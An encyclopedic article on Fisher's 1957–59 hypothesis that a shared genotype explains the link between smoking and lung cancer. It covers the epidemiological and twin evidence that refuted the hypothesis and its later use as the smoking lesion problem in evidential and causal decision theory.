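# Fisher's smoking gene hypothesis and the smoking lesion problem

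## What Fisher claimed and what evidence he had

Fisher's smoking gene hypothesis is the conjecture that the same genes incline a person both to smoke cigarettes and to develop lung cancer, and that smoking does not itself cause the cancer. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald A. Fisher proposed it between 1957 and 1959 as a possible explanation of surveys in which lung cancer patients had smoked more than other people. Epidemiologists rejected it. Philosophers later borrowed its structure for a thought experiment called the smoking lesion, in which an agent believes that smoking is only a sign of a condition that causes cancer and must decide whether to smoke. They use it mainly to test evidential decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news.

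Fisher's reputation led others to consider the conjecture. He had developed the theory of randomised experiments, first for agricultural trials, and had been a professor of genetics at Cambridge.

### The association and its possible causes

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. To look for a cause, the medical statisticians Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients, most of them in London hospitals, with 709 patients of the same sex and age group who had other diseases. Interviewers asked each patient about their smoking history. Nearly all men smoked at the time, so the difference between the two groups of men showed among those who had never smoked regularly and those who smoked heavily. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the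 649 men in the comparison group. Among the men who smoked, 26.0 per cent of the cancer patients had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others. Doll and Hill estimated that smokers at that level had about fifty times the risk of non-smokers after the age of 45, though they called this estimate speculative.

Doll and Hill acknowledged that an association like this could also arise if lung cancer caused people to smoke, or if some third factor caused both. They dismissed the first possibility because their patients had taken up smoking before any symptoms appeared. They also dismissed the second, because they could not think of anything likely to produce the habit and then, 20 to 50 years later, the disease. This reason is weaker because it depends on what two investigators could imagine, and it did not rule out Fisher's suggestion.

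Fisher proposed the genotype, a person's genetic make-up, as a possible common cause of smoking and lung cancer. On this hypothesis, the genotype causes each separately, so they occur together although neither causes the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a fork produces an association. Suppose that half of a population carries a certain genotype, that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers smoke, and that 10 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of non-carriers get lung cancer, whether or not they smoke. On average, 1,000 smokers will include 800 carriers and 82 people with lung cancer, while 1,000 non-smokers will include 200 carriers and 28 people with lung cancer. Smokers get the disease nearly three times as often, even though smoking does not cause it in this example.

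Learning that a stranger in this population smokes raises the estimated risk that they will get lung cancer, but not if they are already known to be a carrier, because carriers have a 10 per cent risk whether or not they smoke. Philosophers and statisticians say that the genotype screens off smoking from cancer, which means that once the genotype is known, smoking gives no further information about the disease. In symbols, P(cancer | genotype and smoking) = P(cancer | genotype). If smoking did damage the lungs, the equation would fail, because smokers would get more cancer than non-smokers of the same genotype. A full case for Fisher's hypothesis would therefore need evidence that the genotype influences both smoking and cancer, and that smoking does not itself cause cancer.

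### The letters of 1957 and the lecture of 1958

The dispute began when the *British Medical Journal* published an editorial demanding that the public be told of the hazards of cigarettes through "all the modern devices of publicity". Cook (1980), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, dates the editorial to 29 June 1957. A week later Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, protested that the investigators had stopped discussing alternative explanations, but did not say what they were. Another correspondent, Robert McCurdy, complained of the omission, and on 3 August Fisher named two. One was that incipient cancer, or chronic inflammation preceding it, helps to make people smoke. The other was that "the individual genotype" influences both smoking and cancer.

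Fisher set out the general argument behind the letters in a lecture published the following spring, *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958). When A and B go together, he explained, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else, X, may cause both. He borrowed an example from the statistician Udny Yule. Britain had many divorces in years when it imported many apples, but nobody thought the apples caused the divorces. An experimenter can remove the doubt by randomising, which means using dice or random numbers to decide which subjects receive A. Neither B nor X can then have caused A, because chance determined who received it. For smoking, this would mean picking teenagers at random, forbidding a thousand of them ever to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher did not blame the medical investigators for failing to run such a trial, but he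 held that without one, researchers should make every effort to exclude the other possibilities before anyone asserts causation. He complained that committees reporting to the Medical Research Council, the British public body behind Doll and Hill's work, and to the American Cancer Society were now claiming proof, although Hill had been unwilling to do so when Fisher first spoke to him about it. Meanwhile, further research had largely repeated the same kind of survey.

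Fisher also considered the idea that cancer causes smoking. He observed that people reach for a cigarette after a small disappointment or delay, and suggested that someone with a slight, unfelt inflammation of the lung might do so more often. On this view, it would be cruel to take cigarettes from a man in "the fifteen years of approaching lung cancer." But Doll and Hill dated the start of the habit to 20 to 50 years before the disease, so a fifteen-year condition could make an existing smoker smoke more but could hardly explain why most of the patients began.

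Fisher thought a common cause was the more likely explanation, though he wrote, "I do not put forth any explanation as proved, but as requiring investigation." He asked for two investigations, one into inhaling and one into whether smokers and non-smokers differ genetically. He also called it perfectly rational for a man to give up smoking "as a kind of insurance" against a danger he could not assess. He opposed a publicly funded campaign to frighten a hundred million smokers before anyone knew they had something to fear. His tone was often less measured than his claim. In the second of the 1957 letters, he predicted that the anti-smoking case would end as a "catastrophic and complacent howler".

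### The twins

Fisher could investigate the genetic question with existing methods. Monozygotic twins develop from one egg and share a genotype, while dizygotic twins develop from two eggs and are genetically no closer than other siblings. If monozygotic pairs resemble each other more in some trait, and both kinds of twins grew up in equally similar surroundings, the extra resemblance suggests that genes influence the trait.

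In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, a letter to *Nature* of 12 July, Fisher (1958) reported the smoking habits of adult male twins from Tübingen, Frankfurt and Berlin, using data supplied by the German geneticist Otmar von Verschuer. Of 51 monozygotic pairs, 33 were wholly alike: 9 pairs of non-smokers, 22 of cigarette smokers and 2 of cigar smokers. Another 6 pairs differed in minor ways (for example, both twins smoked cigars but one sometimes smoked a pipe), and 12 differed distinctly. Of 31 dizygotic pairs, only 11 were wholly alike and 16 differed distinctly.

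A *New Scientist* columnist who signed himself "Geminus" suggested instead that because everyone treats identical twins as a unit, they may copy each other's habits more than other twins do. Eliot Slater, of the Maudsley Hospital in London, soon sent Fisher the records of a further group of twins, mostly female. These records bore on the columnist's suggestion because about half of the identical pairs had grown up apart. Fisher's "Cancer and Smoking", published in *Nature* on 30 August 1958, reported the figures.

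| Twin pairs | Number of pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German men, monozygotic | 51 | 12 | 24% |
| German men, dizygotic | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| Slater's twins, monozygotic | 53 | 9 | 17% |
| Slater's twins, dizygotic | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Slater's monozygotic pairs, separated at or soon after birth | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| Slater's monozygotic pairs, not separated | 26 | 5 | 19% |

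(Online transcriptions of the letters misprint two of the totals, giving 31 for 51 and 33 for 53; the subtotals settle the correct figures.)

Both samples are small, but the gap between the two kinds of twins is wide in each. If there were no real difference, a gap this wide would turn up about once or twice in a hundred such samples. The separated pairs are a good reply to Geminus, since they were, if anything, slightly more alike than the pairs raised together. Fisher did not report whether the separated twins later met, or how similar their adoptive homes were, so shared surroundings may still have had some influence. Still, he had made a reasonable case that genes affect whether and what people smoke.

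### From the genotype to lung cancer

Neither of Fisher's letters gives any figures on lung cancer among the twins. The data cover only smoking, so they support his claim that genes influence smoking but not his claim that the same genes influence lung cancer.

Fisher relied on analogy for the second arm. He pointed out in the letters of 1957, and again in the lecture, that inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often, how early and in what form they develop cancer. In humans, the gene for blood group A makes stomach cancer more likely. He moved directly from this evidence to the smoking classes, such as non-smokers, cigarette smokers and pipe smokers. If these groups differ genetically, he wrote in the July letter, one would expect them to differ in cancer incidence too.

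Groups with different genes will probably differ somewhat in their rates of some diseases, but Fisher's hypothesis requires much more. The genes that incline people to smoke, or others that regularly accompany them, must affect the lung in particular. They must raise the risk of cancer there, though they could as easily lower it, and raise it enough to match the contrast in the surveys. The evidence from mice and blood groups establishes none of this. The stomach example is also hard to reconcile with Doll and Hill's results. They found no association between smoking and the other cancers in their study, which were mainly of the stomach and large bowel. A general genetic proneness to cancer would not produce that pattern.

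Evidence for the second arm would also have left the last part of the hypothesis open. Genes might both incline people to smoke and raise their risk of lung cancer, while smoking raised that risk further. Fisher's reasoning in the July letter allows for this. He argued that one could confidently infer causation from the association only if the smoking classes were genetically alike. The twin evidence suggested they were not, which weakens that inference but doesn't show that smoking does not cause lung cancer.

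### Inhaling and pipes

Fisher had a more direct objection to the view that smoke causes the disease. If smoke reaching the lung produces cancer, people who inhale should get more of it. Doll and Hill had asked their patients about this, and 61.6 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2 per cent of the smokers in the comparison group. This small difference disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed and allowed for age and sex, but neither comparison showed the expected excess of inhalers among the cancer patients.

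Fisher pointed out in his lecture that the combined figures might understate the anomaly. Heavy smokers were more likely to inhale than light smokers and had more lung cancer, so the cancer patients should have included more inhalers than the comparison group even if inhaling had no effect. A fair test had to compare people who smoked the same amount. Fisher obtained the necessary counts and published them in *Inhaling* (Fisher 1959), the last item in a pamphlet of his letters and lectures.

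| Maximum cigarettes a day | Male smokers with lung cancer | Inhalers expected | Inhalers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 24 | 10.7 | 7 |
| 5–14 | 208 | 138.4 | 142 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 153.1 | 133 |
| 25–49 | 174 | 109.1 | 96 |
| 50 or more | 45 | 33.3 | 21 |
| Total | 647 | 444.6 | 399 |

The expected numbers come from the comparison group. Of the 201 men there who smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day, 157 inhaled. At the same rate, 153 of the 196 cancer patients in that class would have been inhalers, but only 133 were. Over all classes the shortfall is about 46 men, or 10 per cent, and Fisher calculated that it was significant at about the 1 per cent level. By the Medical Research Council's reasoning, inhaling must therefore prevent lung cancer. Fisher did not believe this. He meant it as a *reductio*, to show that anyone who refused to infer protection from this association had no right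 to infer harm from the one between smoking and lung cancer.

He also accused the statisticians of saying as little about the result as possible, which was unfair to their first report. Doll and Hill had given the percentages in 1950, called the result anomalous and proposed to accept it until someone had measured the smoke particles that carried the carcinogen. An editorial in the same journal, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), had called it unexpected. Fisher was more justified in complaining that their later survey of some 40,000 British doctors left the question out. The charge of concealment still reached Parliament. In July 1959 the Minister of Health denied that the Council had suppressed anything, and added that cigarette smokers ran a much higher risk whether or not they inhaled (Hansard, 1959).

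As the minister's last point indicates, the table compares smokers only with other smokers, so it does not change the contrast between smokers and non-smokers. The finding was also less stable than Fisher's test implied. A correspondent in The Spectator's *Lung cancer and smoking* cited Doll and Hill's 1952 figures, from a study of 1,400 patients, which seemed to show no effect of inhaling in either direction. A shortfall of inhalers is also not evidence for a smoking gene in particular, because Fisher's supposition that inhalers and non-inhalers might differ in genotype could have explained an excess of inhalers just as easily.

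Pipes raised a similar difficulty. Among Doll and Hill's patients who had smoked only pipes or only cigarettes, pipe smokers made up 5.7 per cent of those with lung cancer and 9.7 per cent of the others. Pipe smokers used less tobacco, but that did not fully explain the difference. In his lecture Fisher went through the available explanations of why the stronger smoke should do less harm, including the cigarette paper, the higher temperature at which a cigarette burns and the lighter fermentation of Virginia tobacco, and called them special pleading. His own explanation was that pipe smokers are a different sort of men, "made that way". He also mentioned the obvious reply, which an American woman had put to him, that cigarette smokers inhale and pipe smokers do not. The only evidence against that reply was the odd result about inhaling, so the argument from pipes depended on the argument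 from inhaling.

### The rise of the disease

Fisher's remaining argument concerned the rise in lung cancer over time. In his letters of 1957 he noted that better diagnosis had inflated the figures, but that it should have done so equally for both sexes, so men and women could still be compared. Over fifty years smoking had increased greatly among women and little, if at all, among men, yet lung cancer had increased faster in men. He concluded that more smoking could not be causing the rise in cancer. The argument persuaded some lay readers. Pharos (1959), a columnist in *The Spectator*, repeated it along with the point about inhaling, and went further than Fisher by adding that lung cancer "might just as well" cause smoking. But Fisher's argument assumes that a change in smoking soon affects cancer rates, and Doll and Hill had already remarked in 1950 that most women then old enough to be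 at risk of lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently begun.

McCurdy had objected that genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers could not explain why lung cancer was becoming more common, and Fisher agreed at once: "I have never thought that it would be charged with this task." The genetic make-up of a population does not change much in a few decades. Fisher thought the rise in lung cancer might have a different cause from the difference in rates between smokers and non-smokers. He suggested the growth of cities as a cause of the rise, since lung cancer was more common there than in the country.

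This is consistent, but to the extent that the rise was real, something other than genes was causing much of the lung cancer of the 1950s. Fisher had to hold that this cause was not the cigarette, even though the disease was concentrated among cigarette smokers. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the rejection of his hypothesis in the 1950s depended on the time trends.

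## How epidemiology tested and rejected the hypothesis

Fisher proposed a gene without working out how strongly it would have to be associated with smoking. Cornfield, Haenszel, Hammond and three other American researchers (1959) calculated a minimum in *Smoking and lung cancer: Recent evidence and a discussion of some questions*. They concluded, partly from a short piece of algebra in an appendix, that cigarette smokers' excess risk was too great to arise from an indirect association with some other factor.

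### How strong the gene would have to be

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a gene does. A fraction p1 of smokers and a smaller fraction p0 of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers get lung cancer with probability R1, and everyone else with the lower probability R0. The risk ratio, meaning the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

RR = [p1R1 + (1 − p1)R0] / [p0R1 + (1 − p0)R0].

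Multiply the non-smokers' risk by p1, multiply the smokers' risk by p0, and take the difference. Most of the terms cancel:

p1 × (non-smokers' risk) − p0 × (smokers' risk) = R0(p1 − p0).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so RR cannot exceed p1/p0. This is known as the Cornfield condition. A common cause can by itself account for a risk ratio of RR only if it is at least RR times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The risk ratio reaches p1/p0 only when R0 is zero, meaning that nobody without the genotype gets the disease. In the invented population described earlier, the genotype was four times as common among smokers but raised their risk to only about three times that of non-smokers, because some people without the genotype also got cancer.

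Cornfield and colleagues worked with a risk ratio for lung cancer of about nine between smokers and non-smokers. For the gene to explain that ratio, at most one non-smoker in nine could carry it, even if every smoker did. Zwahlen (2009) recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that they put the ratio for heavy smokers at about sixty, in which case at most one non-smoker in sixty could carry the gene.

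The gene would also have to be more common among people who smoked more. *Smoking and Lung Cancer: A Statement of the Public Health Service* (Burney, 1959), by the US Surgeon General, summarises Doll and Hill's survey of British doctors. The age-adjusted death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. If every heavy smoker had the gene and nobody without it died of the disease, which are the assumptions most favourable to Fisher, then 52 per cent of moderate smokers, 28 per cent of light smokers and 4 per cent of non-smokers would have to have it.

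A gene this common among smokers would still fail to explain the association if it had little effect on the risk of lung cancer. Later writers often credited Cornfield and colleagues with proving this, but Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, shows that they proved only the condition on p1/p0. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives both requirements and describes Ding and VanderWeele's sharper limit, which combines them. If the gene is k times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by g, the largest risk ratio it can produce is kg/(k + g − 1). If k and g are equal, each must be about 17.5 to produce a risk ratio of nine.

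The algebra in the 1959 paper sets a minimum that some undiscovered gene might meet, so it does not justify Leppälä's description of the paper as a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. Zwahlen more accurately writes that Cornfield and colleagues could not truly refute all the counter-arguments. They compared how well the rival hypotheses explained each kind of evidence, and judged it very unlikely that a suitable factor would ever be found.

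Researchers looked for a trait that could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Lilienfeld (1962), in *The Case Against the Cigarette*, reported that smokers drank more alcohol and black coffee than non-smokers, changed jobs more often and took part in more athletics, but that none of these differences was large enough to explain the link. In his own survey, the "neurotic trait" most strongly associated with smoking was very often wanting to smash things for no good reason. Poole reports that 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers had this trait, a ratio of 2.6. Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, admitted that such searches can miss the relevant factor because nobody knows what to look for.

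### Replies to Fisher's other arguments

Fisher's most awkward evidence for his critics was that Doll and Hill's lung cancer patients inhaled no more than other smokers. By 1962, according to Lilienfeld, three newer studies had found more lung cancer among cigarette smokers who inhaled than among those who did not. Lilienfeld could not explain why Doll and Hill's result was different, but he thought the evidence as a whole was now enough to answer Fisher.

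This also weakened the argument from pipe smoking. Hammond and Horn had followed 187,783 American men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. Burney's table of their results gives yearly lung cancer death rates of 12.8 per 100,000 for men who had never smoked, 13.1 for those who smoked only cigars, 38.5 for pipes only and 127.2 for cigarettes only. The pipe figure is based on 18 deaths and the cigar figure on 7. If smoke damages the lung and pipe smokers seldom inhale, their rate should be low. Fisher's view that pipe smokers were a different sort of men fits the same figures, so the figures do not settle the matter, but the low rate among pipe smokers is no longer an objection to the causal explanation.

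Fisher's comparison of men and women did not account for the decades between starting to smoke and developing lung cancer. Even in 1955, 67.5 per cent of American women had never smoked, compared with 22.9 per cent of men. Burney added that non-smoking women died of lung cancer at about the same rate as non-smoking men. Lilienfeld still thought women might be somewhat less susceptible. Women's lung cancer rates also rose steeply in later decades, as women who had smoked since their youth grew old.

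Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, hold that the rapid rise in lung cancer effectively refuted Fisher, who had suggested that the growth of cities might explain it. Hammond and Horn's figures, as Burney reports them, make cities a poor explanation. Among men who had never smoked regularly and lived in cities of more than 50,000 people, the lung cancer death rate was 14.7 per 100,000, compared with about 71 among regular smokers in smaller cities and towns. City life may have contributed, but most of the new cancers occurred among smokers.

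Joseph Berkson, another statistician who doubted the causal explanation, raised a difficulty that Fisher had not. Smokers died more often of many diseases, and Berkson found it "quite incredible" that smoking should cause them all. He suggested that non-smokers might be "biologically self-protective", a more general common cause than Fisher's. Cornfield and colleagues replied that the association, measured by ratios, was far stronger for lung cancer than for other diseases. Lilienfeld gave the ratios as about ten for lung cancer and 1.6 for heart disease. Poole considers Cornfield and colleagues' general case for preferring ratios unsound, because the absolute difference in death rates was larger for coronary disease and also carries information about common causes. Poole thinks Berkson reasoned correctly that either something was badly wrong with the surveys or smoking caused many diseases.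 Smoking does cause many diseases, and Lilienfeld had already pointed out that tobacco contains many substances and that radiation also causes several unrelated illnesses.

Laboratory work gave reason to expect that smoke would be harmful. Lilienfeld reported that tobacco tar had produced skin cancer in mice and, when applied to the lining of the bronchus, lung cancer in a dog. Pathologists had found precancerous changes more often in the airways of smokers. This evidence supported the epidemiology but could not replace it, because nobody had yet given an animal lung cancer by making it breathe cigarette smoke.

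### Giving up smoking

If a gene causes lung cancer and smoking does not, quitting cannot lower anyone's risk, because it doesn't change their genes. Yet people who quit got less lung cancer than those who kept smoking. Burney's statement includes Hammond and Horn's death rates for well-established cases, with former smokers grouped by how much they used to smoke.

| Smoking history | Still smoking: deaths per 100,000 | Stopped at least ten years before: deaths per 100,000 |
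|---|---|---|
| Less than a pack a day | 57.6 | 8.3 |
| A pack a day or more | 157.1 | 60.5 |

Men who had never smoked had a rate of 3.4.

Fisher had dismissed this kind of evidence as a restatement of the original association. Smokers choose whether to stop, and those who succeed may have genes that inclined them less to smoke. He was right that the comparison is not an experiment. Lilienfeld proposed an experiment that would answer Fisher's objection by randomly assigning some smokers to stop, though he doubted that anyone could carry it out.

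However, the Cornfield condition sets a minimum for the genetic difference that Fisher's reply requires. Among men who smoked less than a pack a day, those who continued died of lung cancer 6.9 times as often as those who had stopped long before. The gene would have to be at least 6.9 times as common among the men who continued, although both groups had started smoking and smoked similar amounts. Burney also noted that the death rate fell further the longer men had gone without cigarettes. To explain this, Fisher would have to add that the earlier a man had stopped, the less likely he was to carry the gene. A simpler explanation is that smoking causes damage that stops accumulating when a man quits.

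### Identical twins who differ in smoking

Fisher had used twins to show that genes influence smoking. Comparing twins can also show whether smoking matters once genes are held constant. If Fisher's hypothesis is true, a smoker should be no more likely to get lung cancer than an identical twin who has never smoked. Kaprio and Koskenvuo called this comparison a critical test of the hypothesis in their twelve-year study, *Twins, smoking and mortality* (1989).

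It was difficult to find enough twin pairs to test the hypothesis, because most monozygotic twins have similar smoking habits and most smokers never get lung cancer. Early twin studies found only small differences in mortality between smokers and their non-smoking twins. *Smoking and mortality* (Floderus, Cederlof and Friberg, 1988) later reported a 21-year follow-up of twins in the Swedish registry. Among monozygotic pairs in which only one twin smoked, four smokers died of lung cancer and none of their non-smoking twins did. Among dizygotic pairs in which only one twin smoked, 17 smokers and 2 non-smokers died of it. The monozygotic result is as expected if smoking causes the disease, but if smoking had no effect, all four deaths would still be among the smokers one time in sixteen by chance.

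Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues (2017), in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, had far more data. They combined the twin registries of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, so their data partly overlap with those of the earlier Finnish and Swedish studies. Questionnaires had recorded the twins' smoking before any diagnosis, and national cancer registries supplied the diagnoses. Over a median of 28.5 years, 1,508 of the 115,407 twins developed lung cancer. The table covers the pairs in which one twin smoked and the other never had. The hazard ratio compares the rates at which the smoking and never-smoking twins developed lung cancer, and the range in brackets is its 95 per cent confidence interval.

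| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Only the smoker got lung cancer | Only the never-smoker got it | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monozygotic, one twin had ever smoked | 3,274 | 35 | 5 | 5.4 (2.1–14.0) |
| Dizygotic, one twin had ever smoked | 8,350 | 145 | 28 | 5.0 (3.2–7.9) |
| Monozygotic, one twin smoked at the start of the study | 2,017 | 31 | 4 | 6.0 (2.1–17.3) |
| Dizygotic, one twin smoked at the start of the study | 5,655 | 124 | 20 | 5.9 (3.5–9.8) |

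(The last two rows are part of the first two.)

If smoking had no effect, about half of the 40 cancers in the monozygotic pairs should have occurred in the twin who had never smoked, but only five did. Genes cannot explain the difference, because the twins in each pair have the same genes.

The ratios are lower than the contrast in the whole sample, where 5.7 per cent of current smokers and 0.6 per cent of never-smokers got lung cancer by age 80. The ratio is almost the same in monozygotic and dizygotic pairs. If shared genes explained the gap, it should be lower in monozygotic pairs, because the genes of dizygotic twins differ. The monozygotic figures are too imprecise to rule out some genetic contribution to the association. They also cannot rule out a cause that differs between twins, such as one twin's job, but that is a different hypothesis from Fisher's.

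*Cancer in twin pairs discordant for smoking* (2022) extended the method to eight other sites of tobacco-related cancer, including the bladder, pancreas and larynx. In 109 monozygotic pairs that differed in both smoking and cancer, the hazard ratio was 1.85. The hazard ratio for current smokers was 2.14 when the twins were analyzed as individuals.

Genes probably do affect who gets lung cancer, as Fisher supposed without direct evidence. From the Nordic data, Hjelmborg and colleagues estimated that, where both twins had smoked, genetic differences accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in susceptibility to the disease. A model that allowed for shared upbringing gave 28 per cent, with an interval that reached down to zero.

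### The region 15q25

In 2008 geneticists compared the genomes of people with and without lung cancer and found that certain variants in a region of chromosome 15, called 15q25, were more common in the patients. The region contains genes for nicotinic receptors, the proteins on nerve cells that nicotine attaches to. Variants there are also associated with heavier smoking and stronger nicotine dependence. The region resembles Fisher's gene in that it is linked to both smoking and lung cancer.

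The genetic effects are small. In *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* (2011), Wang, Broderick and colleagues studied 4,343 patients and 1,479 other people, and found odds ratios for lung cancer of 1.44 (1.29–1.62) and 1.35 (1.18–1.55) for two variants. An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when a disease is rare. Each copy of these variants was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day. *Bridging the clinical gaps*, a review of genetic and other markers of lung cancer, cites an analysis of 38,617 smokers in which another variant in the 15q25 region had an odds ratio of 1.33 for heavier smoking.

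These numbers fall far short of the Cornfield condition. An odds ratio of 1.33 means that the variant is at most 1.33 times as common among heavier smokers as among lighter ones, so it alone could not make the heavier smokers' risk more than 1.33 times as high. If the variant multiplies the risk of cancer by 1.44, the limit under the combined formula falls to about 1.08, but in the survey of British doctors, heavy smokers died of lung cancer 3.5 times as often as light smokers. Other genes may add to the effect, but the comparison of monozygotic twins allows for all of them.

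Geneticists have disagreed about whether variants in the region may raise cancer risk only by making people smoke more, or also by making the lung more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues calculated that the extra cigarettes were enough to explain the extra cancer. VanderWeele and colleagues (2012) reached a different conclusion using mediation analysis, which divides a gene's effect into the part that passes through smoking and the part that does not. Pearce and Vandenbroucke report that most of the effect seemed to bypass the number of cigarettes smoked per day, and that VanderWeele and colleagues therefore called Fisher at least "partially right". *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants in the Nicotinic Receptor Genes and Risk of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2014) gave a similar result for one type of lung cancer, with nicotine dependence accounting for only about 15 per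 cent of the association.

The results of mediation analysis depend heavily on how well the researchers measured smoking. Two people who report 20 cigarettes a day may inhale different amounts of smoke and have smoked for different numbers of years. If a variant increases exposure in ways that the daily count misses, mediation analysis will wrongly treat that part of the variant's effect as separate from smoking. Pearce and Vandenbroucke make this objection to VanderWeele's analysis.

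If the variants damage the lung whether or not a person smokes, they should also raise the risk of people who have never smoked. Hjelmborg and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 14,900 patients and 29,485 other people, and a Norwegian survey of some 56,000, in which the best-known variant did not raise the risk of non-smokers. *Association study of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor genes identifies a novel lung cancer susceptibility locus near CHRNA1 in African-Americans* did report an association among never-smokers for another variant in the region, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (1.12–2.26), but this result is much less precise than the evidence against an effect. The variants might still make smokers' lungs more vulnerable to smoke, but that would give carriers a reason not to smoke, whereas under Fisher's hypothesis smoking would be harmless. In 2018, Ji, Bossé and colleagues were still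 tracing how the region affects the risk (*Identification of susceptibility pathways*).

### Why Fisher went wrong

The epidemiologist Paul Stolley reviewed Fisher's part in the controversy in *When Genius Errs* (1991). He concluded that Fisher had failed to examine all the available data and had drawn conclusions too early. Stolley also thought that Fisher's smoking and his consulting work for the tobacco industry might have influenced him. These may help to explain why Fisher held on to his view, but they are not evidence that it was false. Vandenbroucke, whom Poole quotes, found the papers of Fisher and the other sceptics cogent and their logic "impeccable". Stolley's criticism about the data does bear on the argument, because Fisher made much of the odd result about inhaling and gave too little weight to the surveys that followed healthy people for years and found that deaths from lung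 cancer rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked.

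## How the hypothesis became a problem about choice

Fisher argued about what the surveys proved. He said little about what smokers should do, apart from remarking that a man who could not assess the danger might reasonably quit as insurance. A smoker who fully accepted his hypothesis could not expect quitting to protect her. She would still expect people who quit to get less lung cancer than people who carry on, because they are less likely to have the genotype. Quitting would therefore be evidence that her own risk is lower, and the problem is whether such evidence gives her a reason to quit.

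"Geminus", the *New Scientist* columnist who disputed the twin evidence in 1958, was already worried about how smokers would take the idea. He rejected what he called its corollary, that people who are going to die of lung cancer will do so whether they smoke or not, and wrote, "I hope that heavy smokers will not seek some kind of solace" in it. Fisher quoted the passage in a footnote to his letter of 30 August as an example of "modern publicity", and reprinted it the next year in his pamphlet, *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*. He complained there about the columnist's methods but did not address the point about solace. His hypothesis implies only that smoking makes no difference to a person's chance of lung cancer, not that anyone is bound to die of it. Even this weaker claim is enough to give a heavy smoker some comfort.

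### Two rules for choosing

The corollary resembles a well-known piece of bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. A smoker could likewise argue that she would rather have smoked whether or not she gets lung cancer. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, because one act has the better outcome in every possible state of the world. It fails for the student because studying makes him more likely to pass, and it would fail for the smoker too if smoking causes cancer.

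According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the student's mistake is to ignore that studying is evidence that he will pass, while according to causal decision theory (CDT), it is to ignore that studying helps cause him to pass. Both theories recommend studying. Their recommendations can differ when an act is evidence of an outcome it does not help cause, as smoking is for someone who believes Fisher's hypothesis.

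EDT gives an act A the value

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

S is a possible state of the world, such as getting cancer or not getting it, and u measures how much the agent wants each outcome. The probability of each state is conditional on the act, so V(A) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she will do A.

CDT replaces the conditional probability. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the value of an act is

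U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The agent uses the same probabilities P(K) for every act, so an act does not count as better merely because it is a sign that things are already in her favour. Lewis objected in *Causal decision theory* that the older rule recommends an irrational policy of managing the news.

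The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take a closed box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the box contains the million. Causal decision theory (CDT) favours taking both, because the choice cannot change what is in them.

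People's intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, so it could not settle which rule was better. Philosophers therefore looked for cases with the same structure and an answer that people would accept. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, describes these cases as "less fantastic" than the original and reports that almost everyone agrees the agent should do whatever corresponds to taking both boxes. Many of them are medical Newcomb problems, in which an attractive act is a harmless symptom of a condition that causes disease. Nozick's article already contained one about an inherited disease, and Fisher's hypothesis supplied another.

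### From the gene to the lesion

A smoker of this kind appears in a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis on 21 May 1972 (Stalnaker 1980, *Letter to David Lewis*). Stalnaker had just come across Newcomb's problem and thought that the only rational choice was to take both boxes. To make the theory agree, he proposed replacing P(S | A), the probability of a state S given an act A, with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would happen". He wrote that an act can be evidence of a good state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to perform the act.

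Stalnaker's man is deciding whether to smoke, and he finds two explanations of the statistics equally likely. One is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to accompany a genetic tendency to be nervous, and nervous people often take up smoking. If the second explanation is true, he has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition. Stalnaker thought it clear that the man should consider how likely he would be to get cancer if he were to smoke, rather than the conditional probability of cancer given that he smokes. The letter does not name Fisher, but the second explanation is close to his. Fisher had written in August 1958 that people might adopt their smoking habits partly because of their "personal temperaments and dispositions".

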